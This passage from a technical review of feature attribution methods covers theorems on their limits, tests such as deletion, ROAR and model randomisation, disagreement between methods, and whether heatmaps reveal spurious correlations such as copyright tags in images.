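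*Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) shows such "shadows" in two-dimensional experiments. It proposes a variant that first averages the model's responses over a broad region, then narrows towards the input. In this variant, the shadows became much weaker but did not disappear.

### Asking the model directly

Two more evaluations are enough to distinguish f from g. At x = 0.9 and x = 1.1, g outputs 1.08 and 0.88, so the applicant should use less credit. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this approach of defining the end task precisely and then querying the model about it. They support it with a theorem about direct queries and with experiments on eight datasets, and conclude that once the task is defined, repeated model evaluations can outperform many attribution methods that are more complex.

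The number of model evaluations needed depends on the task. Checking a small increase and a small decrease for each of 1,000 features takes 2,000 evaluations, which is trivial for most credit models. Checking every pair of features means testing about 500,000 pairs. If the user is looking for undesirable behaviour that occurs in 5% of a region, 100 random queries will miss it with probability 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If it occurs in one case in a million, those queries will almost certainly miss it.

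Defining the task also helps in choosing between attribution methods. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* shows that eight of them, including SHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and the plain gradient, approximate the model locally with a simpler function. They differ only in the neighbourhood they cover and how they measure the approximation error. For g, the plain gradient correctly gives −1 for the immediate surroundings of the input, while integrated gradients correctly gives an average slope of +1 for the stretch from 0 to 1. Bilodeau and colleagues likewise identify a narrow task for which plain gradients work.

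### How often does the worst case occur?

The theorems establish that misleading cases exist in a class of models, but not how often training produces one. For a single feature, the risk depends on how sharply the function bends. Let d be the distance from the baseline to the input, and suppose the slope changes by at most β per unit of x. Dividing a complete method's score by d gives the average slope, and the slope at the input can differ from this average by at most βd/2.

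For g, β is 4 and d is 1, so the average slope of 1 could differ from the slope at the input by as much as 2, and the two could have opposite signs. If the user moves the baseline to 0.9, the score becomes 1 − 1.08 = −0.08 and the average slope becomes −0.8. The possible error is now only 0.2, so the slope at the input must be negative. A nearby baseline thus makes the score reliable for small changes, but the score no longer describes large ones.

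Users normally don't know β for a trained network. Ancona and colleagues found sign errors on Inception V3, so the problem isn't confined to constructed functions, although they measured the effect of removing pixels rather than changing them slightly. How much the theorem matters in practice therefore depends on what the user knows about the model besides its scores.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, make that knowledge part of the definition. (They have since retitled the paper *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*) They start from the class of functions that the model might be. Learning the prediction at x₀ leaves only the functions with that output, F_predict. Learning the explanation too leaves a smaller set, F_explain. The explanation is informative if

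Rad(F_explain) < Rad(F_predict)

where Rad is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the functions in a set can fit random labels. Ruling out a few functions is not enough if the remaining ones can still fit any labels equally well.

| Explanation | Not informative if the model could be | Informative if the model must be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function, any polynomial, or a linear function with tiny wiggles | Linear, a polynomial of limited degree and coefficients, or a function whose slopes are limited and change slowly |
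| SHAP | A decision tree of any depth, or a sum of such trees with one per feature | A decision tree of limited depth |

The result for gradients is unsurprising, because a function can have any slope at one point and behave differently a short distance away. SHAP uses values from much more of the input space, so its failure needs a different argument. The SHAP values at x₀ depend on the model's average output and on its outputs at points that share at least one coordinate with x₀. An unlimited tree can isolate any finite sample of points that share no coordinate with x₀ in tiny regions and assign them arbitrary outputs, without changing the average or the shared-coordinate outputs. The model's outputs at the sampled points therefore can't be inferred from the SHAP values at x₀.

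Günther and colleagues also show that the developer can add the missing knowledge to the explanation. A locally stable explanation comes with a radius and a limit on how fast the explanation changes within it. For example, the gradient of g at x = 1 is −1. If the developer adds that the slope changes by at most 4 per unit, the user can work out that the slope stays negative within 1/4 of x = 1, so g falls as x rises from 0.75 to 1.25. This is consistent with the table, where g peaks at 0.75.

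The paper's conclusion that current local explanations are "meaningless" unless the developer vouches for the simplicity of the function or the stability of the explanation is stronger than its definition supports. A gradient that is uninformative in this sense still gives the correct slope at x₀, which is what some users need. The definition also treats every function in the class as equally possible, whereas training favours some over others. The claim is most convincing for a person disputing a decision, who has no access to the model and cannot make up for a vague explanation with further queries.

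### When equally good models disagree

Correlated features create a problem even in linear models, which are simple enough for gradients to be fully informative. Suppose two thermometers hang side by side and give almost identical readings, x₁ and x₂. A model that computes 0.8x₁ + 0.2x₂ predicts the temperature as well as one that computes 0.2x₁ + 0.8x₂, but the two models give clear and opposite rankings of the thermometers' importance.

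Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turn this observation into a theorem about rankings of overall feature importance. They want a ranking to be faithful, stable and complete. A faithful ranking follows the scores of the model in question, a stable ranking is the same for every equally good model, and a complete ranking orders every pair of features. Complete here does not mean that the scores add up to the output. The three requirements conflict whenever two equally good models order a pair of features differently, because one fixed ranking cannot follow both.

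The proof takes four lines, and nearly all its substance is in the premise that such models exist. Caraker and colleagues derive this premise from symmetry, arguing that if swapping two features makes no difference to the data or the training procedure, either ranking of the two is equally likely. This argument suits the thermometers but suits their own example of income and debt-to-income ratio much less well, since two features can have a correlation of 0.8 without being equally useful for predicting default. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that one step of the derivation, that two features almost never receive exactly equal scores, is informal.

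Their formula for the instability makes the same point. If the scores of two features differ by μ on average, and this difference varies between training runs with standard deviation σ, the chance that a new run reverses the usual order is approximately

Φ(−|μ|/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The chance is 50% when μ is zero, 16% when μ equals σ and 2% when μ is twice σ. The abstract's statement that ranking correlated pairs "reduces to a coin flip" therefore holds only for interchangeable features.

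Caraker and colleagues also study gradient boosting, which builds many decision trees one after another. They predict that when two features have correlation ρ, the model splits on the favoured feature 1/(1 − ρ²) times as often as on the other. They tested this with 100 trees, 2,000 examples and 30 random seeds.

| Splits on the favoured feature, relative to the other | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.7 | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 0.95 |
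|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 1.10 | 1.96 | 5.26 | 10.26 |
| Trees of depth 1 | 1.28 | 1.42 | 1.99 | 2.16 |
| Trees of depth 3 | 1.19 | 1.24 | 1.30 | 1.32 |
| Trees of depth 10 | 2.23 | 2.28 | 2.49 | 2.62 |

The formula greatly overstates the effect at high correlations, and Caraker and colleagues describe their quantitative bounds as order-of-magnitude predictions. The instability itself looks common. They report it in 68% of 77 public datasets, and on a breast-cancer dataset one pair reversed order 48% of the time.

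The paper is a preprint by three independent researchers. A computer has checked the proofs in Lean, a language for formal mathematics. This gives good assurance that the theorems follow from the assumptions, but none that real training satisfies those assumptions. The paper also misreports Bilodeau and colleagues as having proved that completeness and linearity cannot coexist.

It proposes training at least 25 models, averaging their SHAP values and reporting interchangeable features as tied. This is sensible for a researcher who wants to know which features are generally useful for a prediction task. It doesn't help a rejected loan applicant, because the average describes all the models rather than the one that rejected the application.

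### Should models be interpretable from the start?

Some researchers conclude that the problem is post-hoc explanation itself. Günther and colleagues cite Cynthia Rudin, who in 2019 called for an end to post-hoc explanations because they can be "misleading and often wrong". Rudin proposes using models that people can understand directly.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, by the company Guide Labs, applies this idea to a language model with 8 billion parameters, Steerling-8B. The paper makes two main demands on an attribution. The scores must predict the effect of an intervention to within a stated tolerance ξ:

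|actual change − predicted change| ≤ ξ

The intervention must also be of a kind that occurred in the model's training. Ordinary ablation often violates this requirement, since a network that was never trained on blank tokens may respond to one in arbitrary ways. Steerling-8B was trained to fill in masked tokens, so a mask is a natural baseline for it.

The model also passes its internal state through a layer of concepts, drawn from a library of over 33,000, before it chooses a token. The score of each possible token is then an exact sum:

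token score = Σ contributions of the concepts + remainder

Because this last step is a plain sum, each concept's contribution adds directly to the token score, without a bend like the one in g. Guide Labs, the developer of Steerling-8B, reports from its own comparison that the model comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation.

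The paper explicitly acknowledges that the guarantee is narrower than the word "interpretable" suggests. An ordinary transformer still computes the concepts from the text, and a concept labelled "sports" might also carry information about gender. The token scores come from masking one token at a time, so they can still double-count tokens that matter only in combination, as ablation did with x₁x₂. Two training runs that share a list of concepts might also give the same concept different weights, so equally good models could still disagree about how much each concept matters.

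Building in interpretability also doesn't help with the many models already in use. The theorems don't rule out post-hoc attribution for those models when the question is narrow and someone can check the answer. An engineer with 1,000 features can compute integrated gradients, pick the 20 features with the highest scores and vary them directly, which will reveal any false leads. But the shortlist may miss relevant features among the other 980. For example, a feature that enters the model as x − x² has a score of zero at x = 1, so it won't make the shortlist. To look for such features, the engineer should also vary a random sample of the low-scoring ones.

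## How can attributions be tested when the right answer is unknown?

Researchers can vary features directly when they have a shortlist of 20, but pixels and words are too numerous for this and matter mostly in combination. There is also no list of correct scores to compare attributions with. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that anyone who already knew what was important to the model would not need to estimate it. Researchers therefore test attributions indirectly, by altering the input or the model and comparing what happens with what should happen if the attribution is faithful.

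### Deleting the highest-scoring features

Samek and colleagues ran a deletion test, in which they deleted pixels in order of their attribution scores. A steep fall in the model's output suggests that the attribution method found features the model relies on.

Pixels can't be left out of an image, so the tester has to replace them, for example with grey, noise or the average colour. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) replaced the 30 highest-scoring patches in each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs with patches from a blurred copy of the same photograph, which keep the colours but lose the texture. They acknowledge that a different replacement would give different measurements.

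The main objection is that the altered images are unlike anything in the training data. Hooker and colleagues measured how much this matters, using a ResNet-50 with an accuracy of 76.68% on intact ImageNet photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. But a new network trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the useful information was therefore still in the images, and the first network failed largely because it had not been trained on such images.

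A deletion curve mixes these two effects. Comparing each method with a random ranking helps, since random deletion also produces strange images, but it doesn't fully solve the problem. One method may remove a compact region while another removes scattered specks, and a network may react differently to each. The advantage of the test is that it uses the model the attribution is meant to explain.

### Retraining after the deletion

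Hooker and colleagues proposed RemOve And Retrain (ROAR) to separate the two effects. The tester computes an attribution for every training and test image, replaces the highest-scoring 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels with the average colour, and trains a new network from scratch on the result. A better attribution should reduce the new network's accuracy more. They tested 18 variants of attribution methods on three image datasets, and also ran a version that kept the top pixels instead of removing them. The two versions together required 540 altered datasets, with five training runs on each.

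Plain gradients, integrated gradients and Guided Backprop (which sets negative gradients to zero at each ReLU during the backward pass) did worse than a random ranking on every dataset and at every level of removal. They did no better than a simple edge filter. Without retraining, these three methods had appeared to work. SmoothGrad, which averages the attributions of several noisy copies of an image, did not beat the random ranking either. Its variants SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the attributions before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance, did far better.

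The results show how much useful information remains after the deletion, but they are less informative about the original model. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is a different one, but argue that a fall in accuracy is still good evidence that the removed pixels mattered to the original. Unchanged accuracy is weaker evidence that the pixels did not matter. For example, a faithful attribution for the classifier that recognised horses partly by a copyright tag would highlight the tag, and ROAR would remove it from every training image. The new network could then learn to recognise horses by their shape, so accuracy would hardly change and the faithful attribution would score poorly.

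The artificial example that Hooker and colleagues use to justify retraining has the same problem. They generate 16 features from

x = a·z/10 + d·η + ε/10

where the label depends on whether z is positive. Only the first four entries of a are non-zero, so only four features contain any information about the label. All 16 contain the shared noise η, in proportions given by d, and ε is separate noise. Hooker and colleagues take the worst possible ranking, which puts the 12 uninformative features first. Without retraining, deleting these features quickly lowers the accuracy of a linear model, which they regard as a false alarm. With retraining, accuracy stays the same until the informative features start to disappear.

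But the linear model does use the 12 features. It can use them to subtract noise from the other four, much as the model in Haufe and colleagues' example used a suppressor variable. Deleting them therefore worsens the original model's predictions, while a retrained model can cancel the noise using the four informative features alone. The ordinary deletion test correctly identifies what the original model uses, and ROAR correctly identifies where the data contain information about the label.

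ROAR also seems to favour smooth maps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) applied it to CIFAR-10 photographs and found that two methods with smooth maps did slightly better than its own method, InputIBA. Smoothing InputIBA's map closed the gap. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias towards blurry maps in both ROAR and a related test, ROAD. A plausible reason is that neighbouring pixels contain similar information, so the new network can infer scattered deleted pixels from their neighbours but can't do this when a whole region is missing. The new network may also learn from the shape of the gaps, which would help explain how a method could do worse than random.

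### Scrambling the model

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) changes the model instead of the input. If an attribution describes what a network has learned, it should change when that knowledge is destroyed. The first test randomises the weights layer by layer, starting from the output. Sixt and colleagues later applied this test to LRP. The second test trains a network to memorise shuffled labels. This network exceeded 95% accuracy on the training data but did no better than chance on new images.

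Gradients and Grad-CAM, which highlights image regions using the last convolutional layer, passed both tests. Guided Backprop and its combination with Grad-CAM failed. Their maps hardly changed even when every weight was random, and looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no model.

The result for integrated gradients and gradient×input depends on whether the comparison keeps the signs of the scores. When signs were kept, the rank correlation between the old and new maps fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. It stayed high when signs were ignored, and a viewer could still make out the bird in the photograph. The maps stayed similar partly because both methods multiply by the input. In an image of a white digit on black, every black pixel has a value of zero, so its score is zero whatever the weights are. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst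 could mistake the map from a network trained on random labels for a legitimate explanation.

The choice of task can also affect the result. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), Yona and Greenfeld built images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. Plain gradients and Guided Backprop both passed on these tasks, so the test gave no reason to prefer either.

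Binder and colleagues object to using the size of the change to rank methods. They show that pure noise gets an excellent result. The usual measure of similarity between two maps A and B contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the maps, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. With variances of 1 and C = 0.01, two identical maps give 1. Two unrelated noise maps have a covariance of zero and give about 0.005, which counts as almost perfect sensitivity to the model. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, so some of their success may come from this effect.

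Their other argument is that scrambling the upper layers leaves part of the computation intact, so a faithful attribution should sometimes stay similar. Many modern networks have skip connections, which copy activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of a ResNet-34, the new class scores were still clearly correlated with the original ones. Strong activations also tend to remain influential. Suppose two groups contain the same number of activations, but those in one group are five times as large, and random weights give that group a positive total contribution. According to their formula, the other group then has only about a 6% chance of contributing as much.

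Five of the six researchers helped develop LRP, which also did poorly in the randomisation test, so they have an interest in the outcome. Their argument about noise is still easy to verify, and they accept the test as a pass-or-fail check. Their second argument explains why a map might change only a little when the top layers are randomised, but not why Guided Backprop's map stayed the same after every layer was randomised.

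### Inputs that cannot matter

Another approach is to build a model in which some inputs cannot affect the output, so any score they receive is an error. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, arranged four photographs in a 2 × 2 grid. They passed each photograph through the network separately and gave each its own output, so the output for the top-left photograph could not depend on the other three. The bottom-right photograph showed another object of the same class as the top-left one, to catch methods that highlight everything resembling that class.

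Grad-CAM has this problem. It computes one weight for each channel by averaging the gradient over all positions, then multiplies the channel's activations by that weight everywhere. Suppose a channel that detects butterflies has an activation of 5 in the top-left and bottom-right cells and zero in the other two. Only the top-left cell affects the output, with a gradient of 1. The average gradient over the four cells is 0.25, so Grad-CAM gives both butterflies a score of 1.25. On the same activations, gradient×input gives 5 to the first butterfly and 0 to the second.

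Gradient×input and integrated gradients were almost perfect in this test because the gradient of a disconnected input is zero. Their results are therefore little evidence of their quality. Rao and colleagues call the test necessary but not sufficient because it cannot check how a method distributes scores within the correct photograph. A method could pass by scattering random scores there. LRP also did very well, but Rao and colleagues show that rewriting the network in an equivalent form can make some LRP rules assign relevance to pixels that have no influence.

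They also compared methods on ordinary grids, where the network processes all four photographs together. Researchers usually apply Grad-CAM to the last convolutional layer and gradient×input to the pixels, so Grad-CAM explains a much shorter part of the network. At the pixels, gradient×input and integrated gradients were almost as likely to put positive scores outside the correct photograph as inside it. At the last convolutional layer, both located the correct photograph about as well as Grad-CAM. Much of Grad-CAM's apparent advantage therefore came from the layer where people use it.

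Blurring the pixel scores also helped. On the classifier VGG19, heavily blurred integrated gradients at the pixels located the photographs better than Grad-CAM did at the last layer. Blurring did not help gradient×input on networks with batch normalisation. Rao and colleagues attribute this to batch normalisation centring activations around zero, which scrambles the signs of the contributions.

LRP located the photographs well at every depth, but only with suitable settings. Its results at the pixels were poor unless γ was above 0.01. Rao and colleagues suggest that, with the good settings, LRP carries the signs from the last layer down to the pixels and neglects negative contributions in between. Good localisation can thus involve leaving out part of the computation, as it did on CLEVR-XAI.

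### What people do when methods disagree

Practitioners often compare several methods when no single test is conclusive. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two said they almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

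The data scientists cared little about the exact scores, and 24 of them considered scores from different methods not directly comparable. They looked at which features ranked highest (21 people), whether those features had positive or negative scores (19) and how they were ordered (18). One data scientist described a loan application where bankruptcy counted towards the denial in one explanation and against it in another.

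Krishna and colleagues defined measures for these concerns. For example, feature agreement is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common, and rank agreement is the share that also appear in the same position. If one explanation lists income, debt and age, and another lists debt, income and employment, feature agreement is 2/3 and rank agreement is zero. Two researchers using different measures could therefore describe the same pair as mostly agreeing or completely disagreeing.

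They also showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would trust. In 86% of responses, participants used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know how to decide. The study was small, but it suggests that people who run several methods may gain little protection if they cannot resolve conflicts between them.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes adding agreement between attribution methods to the training objective, with a setting for how much disagreement to allow. This might reduce confusion, but it doesn't show which explanation of the original model was right. A model could also meet the objective by becoming closer to linear, since the methods agree on linear models. Sarpong and Commey instead propose a ten-item checklist for reporting the assumptions behind an attribution. That would at least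 let readers see when two methods disagree because they measure different things.

### Preferences for certain words and positions

Some disagreements between attribution methods may come from systematic biases toward certain positions or tokens. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, tested for these biases by training text classifiers on data with nothing to learn. They generated sequences of 20 tokens, such as random mixtures of full stops and commas, and labelled them at random. They trained BERT and the newer ModernBERT ten times each on these sequences and recorded which token each attribution method ranked first. Because the labels were random, no position or token should rank first more often than another.

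The table shows how far the observed distribution over positions is from an even one, on a scale from 0 (no preference) to 1. LIME, one of the methods tested, fits a simple linear model to the classifier's responses to altered inputs.

| Method | Full stops and commas: BERT | Full stops and commas: ModernBERT | Unique punctuation marks: BERT | Unique punctuation marks: ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
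| Plain gradient | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Gradient×input | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Integrated gradients, multiplied by the input | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| SHAP | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| LIME | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.03 |

The plain gradient had the strongest position preference in most settings, and on ModernBERT it strongly favoured the start of the sequence. The preferences also depended on the model. With the unique punctuation marks, attributions for ModernBERT had almost no position preference, but their average preference for particular tokens was stronger than for BERT (0.29 compared with 0.19).

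Two common measures of faithfulness did not detect the problem. One is how much the prediction changes when only the top token is kept, and the other is how much it changes when that token is removed. Both were close to zero for every method because the classifiers had learned nothing from the tokens, so their predictions barely changed.

Kamp and colleagues then trained the same models to recognise statements about cause and effect. They joined three sentences and presented them in all six orders, so that the sentences' content could not explain a preference for one position. Both models classified almost every text correctly. BERT's attributions leaned slightly towards the last sentence, especially for texts without a causal statement.

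The evidence doesn't fully support the researchers' conclusion that these preferences come from the attribution method and not from the model. A classifier trained on random labels may still react more strongly to its first token, and a gradient that highlights this token would then be correct. Differences between methods on the same model show that the choice of method matters, but they don't show which method is wrong.

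They also find that the method that differs most from the others tends to have the strongest preference. For preferences about position, this held in all six combinations of model and artificial dataset. The pattern is partly built into the comparison, because if most methods are fairly close to an even distribution, a method that is far from even will also be far from the rest. An outlier is therefore worth investigating, but it isn't necessarily wrong.

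### Is the explanation unstable, or the model?

In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue that many tests of robustness to small input changes penalize the attribution method for weaknesses of the network. They added a little uniform noise to an image and found that the network misclassified about half of the altered copies. If the network responds so differently to two similar images, a faithful attribution should change too.

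In one study, researchers trained an accurate and an inaccurate version of a network on each of three datasets. An existing sensitivity measure ranked the attribution methods differently for the two versions. On CIFAR-10, integrated gradients ranked last for the accurate network and fourth for the inaccurate one. On chest X-rays, Guided Backprop ranked third for one version and last for the other.

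Their alternative compares an image only with similar images that receive a similar score for the predicted class. They produce the similar images with a generative network trained separately for each image. This measure ranked the methods in the same order for accurate and inaccurate networks, as intended.

Even when two outputs are similar, the model may have used different evidence. For example, f = max(x₁, x₂) outputs 1 at both (1, 0.99) and (0.99, 1). These inputs are almost identical, but gradient×input gives (1, 0) for the first and (0, 1) for the second. Both attributions correctly identify the input that determined the output, yet the measure would penalise the change.

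Kiourti and colleagues found a conflict between robustness and faithfulness. SmoothGrad ranked second for robustness but last for fidelity, which measures how well the summed scores of a random set of pixels predict the effect of deleting those pixels.

### A case where two tests disagree

Binder and colleagues ran a randomisation test and a deletion test on ImageNet classifiers. Plain gradients did better than Guided Backprop on the randomisation test but substantially worse on the deletion test.

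A small artificial example shows how this can happen. Suppose the lower layers of a network produce activations of 5, 3, 2 and 1 for four patches of an image, and the last layer adds them to give a class score of 11. Map A copies the activations and does not depend on the last layer, which is an extreme form of the behaviour that Binder and colleagues describe. Map B consists of random numbers, redrawn each time.

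The engineer later retrains the last layer for a different class, with weights of 0, 0, 3 and 2. The patches now contribute 0, 0, 6 and 2, so the score is 8.

| Test | Map A (copied activations) | Map B (random numbers) |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the maps before and after scrambling the last layer (lower is better) | 1 | 0 on average |
| Original score of 11 after deleting the top two patches (lower is better) | 3 | 5.5 on average |
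| New score of 8 after deleting the top two patches (lower is better) | 8 | 4 on average |

B does better on the randomisation test, and A does better on the first deletion test. If the engineer wants to know which patches to hide from the original network, A is the right choice because hiding any other pair of patches would not lower the score further. An engineer who relied on the randomisation test would have chosen B, which consists of random numbers.

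A is useless if the engineer wants to monitor how an update changes the network, because it still highlights the first two patches, which no longer have any effect. The randomisation test correctly detects this problem, but B doesn't solve it, because the changes in B's map don't match the changes in the network. The engineer needs to run the deletion test on both the old and the new network to check whether the attribution changes as it should.

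The same reasoning applies to ROAR. Suppose a factory wants to remove some of its sensors and train a new model on the rest. ROAR does exactly this, so the objection that it tests a different model doesn't matter here. But if an inspector wants to know which sensor caused yesterday's false alarm, the test has to use the model that raised it. Any values that replace a sensor's readings should also be realistic, such as readings from the same sensor on a normal day.

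## Can attributions reveal faults that are unknown or hidden?

A deletion test only checks features that someone has thought to delete. An engineer who suspects that a model relies on a watermark can remove the watermark and see whether the prediction changes, without using attribution. Attribution would be more useful if it could reveal faults that nobody had suspected. Its chances of doing so depend on whether a person could see the fault in the input and whether the model's owner wants it found.

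### Sorting heatmaps into strategies

The best-known success comes from Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions. The researchers compared a neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of model, on the 9,963 photographs of PASCAL VOC 2007. Both recognised horses accurately. LRP heatmaps showed that the neural network relied on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier relied on the copyright tag mentioned earlier, which appears in about a fifth of the horse photographs.

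The researchers then tested the suspicion by editing images. Cutting out the tag weakened the Fisher vector classifier's prediction but barely changed the neural network's. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

They had noticed the tag in individual heatmaps, but nobody can study thousands of heatmaps one at a time. They therefore developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which groups similar heatmaps:

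1. Compute an LRP heatmap for every image of a class.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size.
3. Group them with spectral clustering, which uses the similarity of each pair.
4. Look for a large gap between successive eigenvalues, which indicates well-separated groups, and inspect those groups.
5. If a picture would help, plot the heatmaps with t-SNE, a technique that places similar items close together.

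Suppose two heatmaps highlight a rider and two highlight a tag, with a similarity of 1 within each pair and 0.05 between heatmaps from different pairs. Let W be the matrix of similarities and D the diagonal matrix of each heatmap's total similarity to the others. The simplest version of spectral clustering computes the eigenvalues of D − W, which here are 0, 0.2, 2.1 and 2.1. The number of eigenvalues before the gap, which here is between 0.2 and 2.1, gives the number of groups, in this case two.

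SpRAy sorted the heatmaps for the Fisher vector classifier's horse images into four groups. The heatmaps in one group highlighted horses and riders, and those in another highlighted hurdles and other riding equipment. In the other two groups, they highlighted the copyright tag, with one group for portrait photographs and one for landscape. Clustering the photographs themselves could easily miss the tag, since very different scenes may have the same tag in the corner.

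The horse result shows that SpRAy can recover a fault its developers already knew about, but the aeroplane result is better evidence that it can find a new one. The network had learned to recognise aeroplanes partly from the padding that preprocessing adds at the borders to make each image square. In aeroplane photographs, this padding was mostly plain blue. The researchers had looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes without noticing the problem, and found it only when SpRAy showed several distinct groups of heatmaps. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

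Lapuschkin and colleagues call SpRAy semi-automated, and people still do the decisive work. Someone has to look at each group, work out what its heatmaps have in common, and judge whether the model's strategy is legitimate. The answer isn't obvious for the hurdles, which do tend to appear near horses. Someone also has to change the suspected feature to confirm that the model uses it. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) extends SpRAy to larger datasets by plotting the results of the spectral analysis in two dimensions, but a person still has to inspect the plot.

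SpRAy is also likely to miss some faults. It split the copyright tag into two groups, probably because the tag's position depended on the photograph's orientation. An artefact that appeared in random places might therefore not form a clear group. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) tested whether SpRAy could identify which training images contained a misleading feature. It struggled when the features were complex or when one group was much smaller than the others. Delzer and Bender work at the Technical University of Berlin, as several of SpRAy's developers did, so they had no obvious reason to be harsh. They knew of no broadly suitable alternative except labelling the images by hand.

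### Planting a fault on purpose

Success stories don't show how often attribution misses a fault, because nobody reports the faults they never found. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, addressed this by training models with known faults. They used X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of ten dog breeds. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. In the hand X-rays, the tag always accompanied the "pre-puberty" class.

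To check that each model had learned the fault, they added the artefact to clean images that the model had assigned to other classes. They counted a model as faulty if more than 85% of these images switched to the artefact's class, and as sound if, for every artefact and class, fewer than 10% switched.

They then compared the heatmaps using SSIM, a standard score of visual similarity. As a rule of thumb, they treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The "ideal map" in the table highlights only the artefact. All the values are for the hand X-rays.

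| Heatmaps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag: faulty model on tagged images, and the ideal map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag: sound model on tagged images, and the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Tag: faulty and sound models on clean images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Blur: faulty model on blurred images, and the ideal map | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
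| Blur: faulty and sound models on clean images | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |

In the first row, an engineer suspects the tag and looks at tagged images, and all four methods highlight it reasonably well. The second row shows that they also highlight it when the model is sound, so a highlighted tag is weak evidence of a fault. On the dog photographs, gradient heatmaps matched the ideal map slightly better for the sound model (0.76) than for the faulty one (0.71). Guided Backprop scores highest in both rows, which fits its tendency to highlight edges whatever the model has learned.

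Some of these false alarms may be partly correct. The test for a sound model counts only changes in the predicted class, so the tag could still have influenced the class score. An engineer can check whether the tag matters by adding and removing it, as Adebayo and colleagues did to classify the models.

The blur results are worse. Even an engineer who suspects the blur gets heatmaps that barely resemble the ideal map. This is partly a limit of heatmaps in general, which can show that the background matters but not that its sharpness does. The size of the failure is uncertain because another table in the appendix lists values from 0.49 to 0.92 for the blur model, under a label that the paper never defines.

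The rows for clean images cover the case where an engineer doesn't know about the fault and happens to see only images without it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods give no clear warning in this case. Their scores don't quite support this. Similarities of 0.35 to 0.39 are weak by their own rule of thumb, so the two models' heatmaps do differ. But the difference is of little use to the engineer, who has no sound model for comparison and can't tell from a slightly unusual heatmap that a hospital tag is the cause.

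If a fifth of the horse images have a tag, an engineer who inspects 20 randomly chosen heatmaps has about a 99% chance of seeing at least one tagged image. If only 1% have a tag, the chance falls to 18%. SpRAy can avoid this problem by processing the whole dataset, but Adebayo and colleagues did not test it. Their results are therefore stronger evidence against inspecting a few heatmaps than against searching through all of them.

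They also tested two other kinds of explanation. TCAV measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user defines with example images, such as "hospital tag". It detected the tag and the stripes when they asked about them, and raised fewer false alarms than the heatmaps. When they asked only about ordinary medical concepts, such as the wrist, they found no significant difference between faulty and sound models. Influence functions, which rank the training images by their effect on a prediction, helped only if the user started from an image containing the artefact. Software that proposes concepts automatically could remove the need to guess the right concept, but the version they tried isolated the tag in only 25% of images and did not work for stripes or blur.

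The researchers then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Only some participants received a warning about possible artefacts. The table gives the median answers.

| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
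|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmap | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

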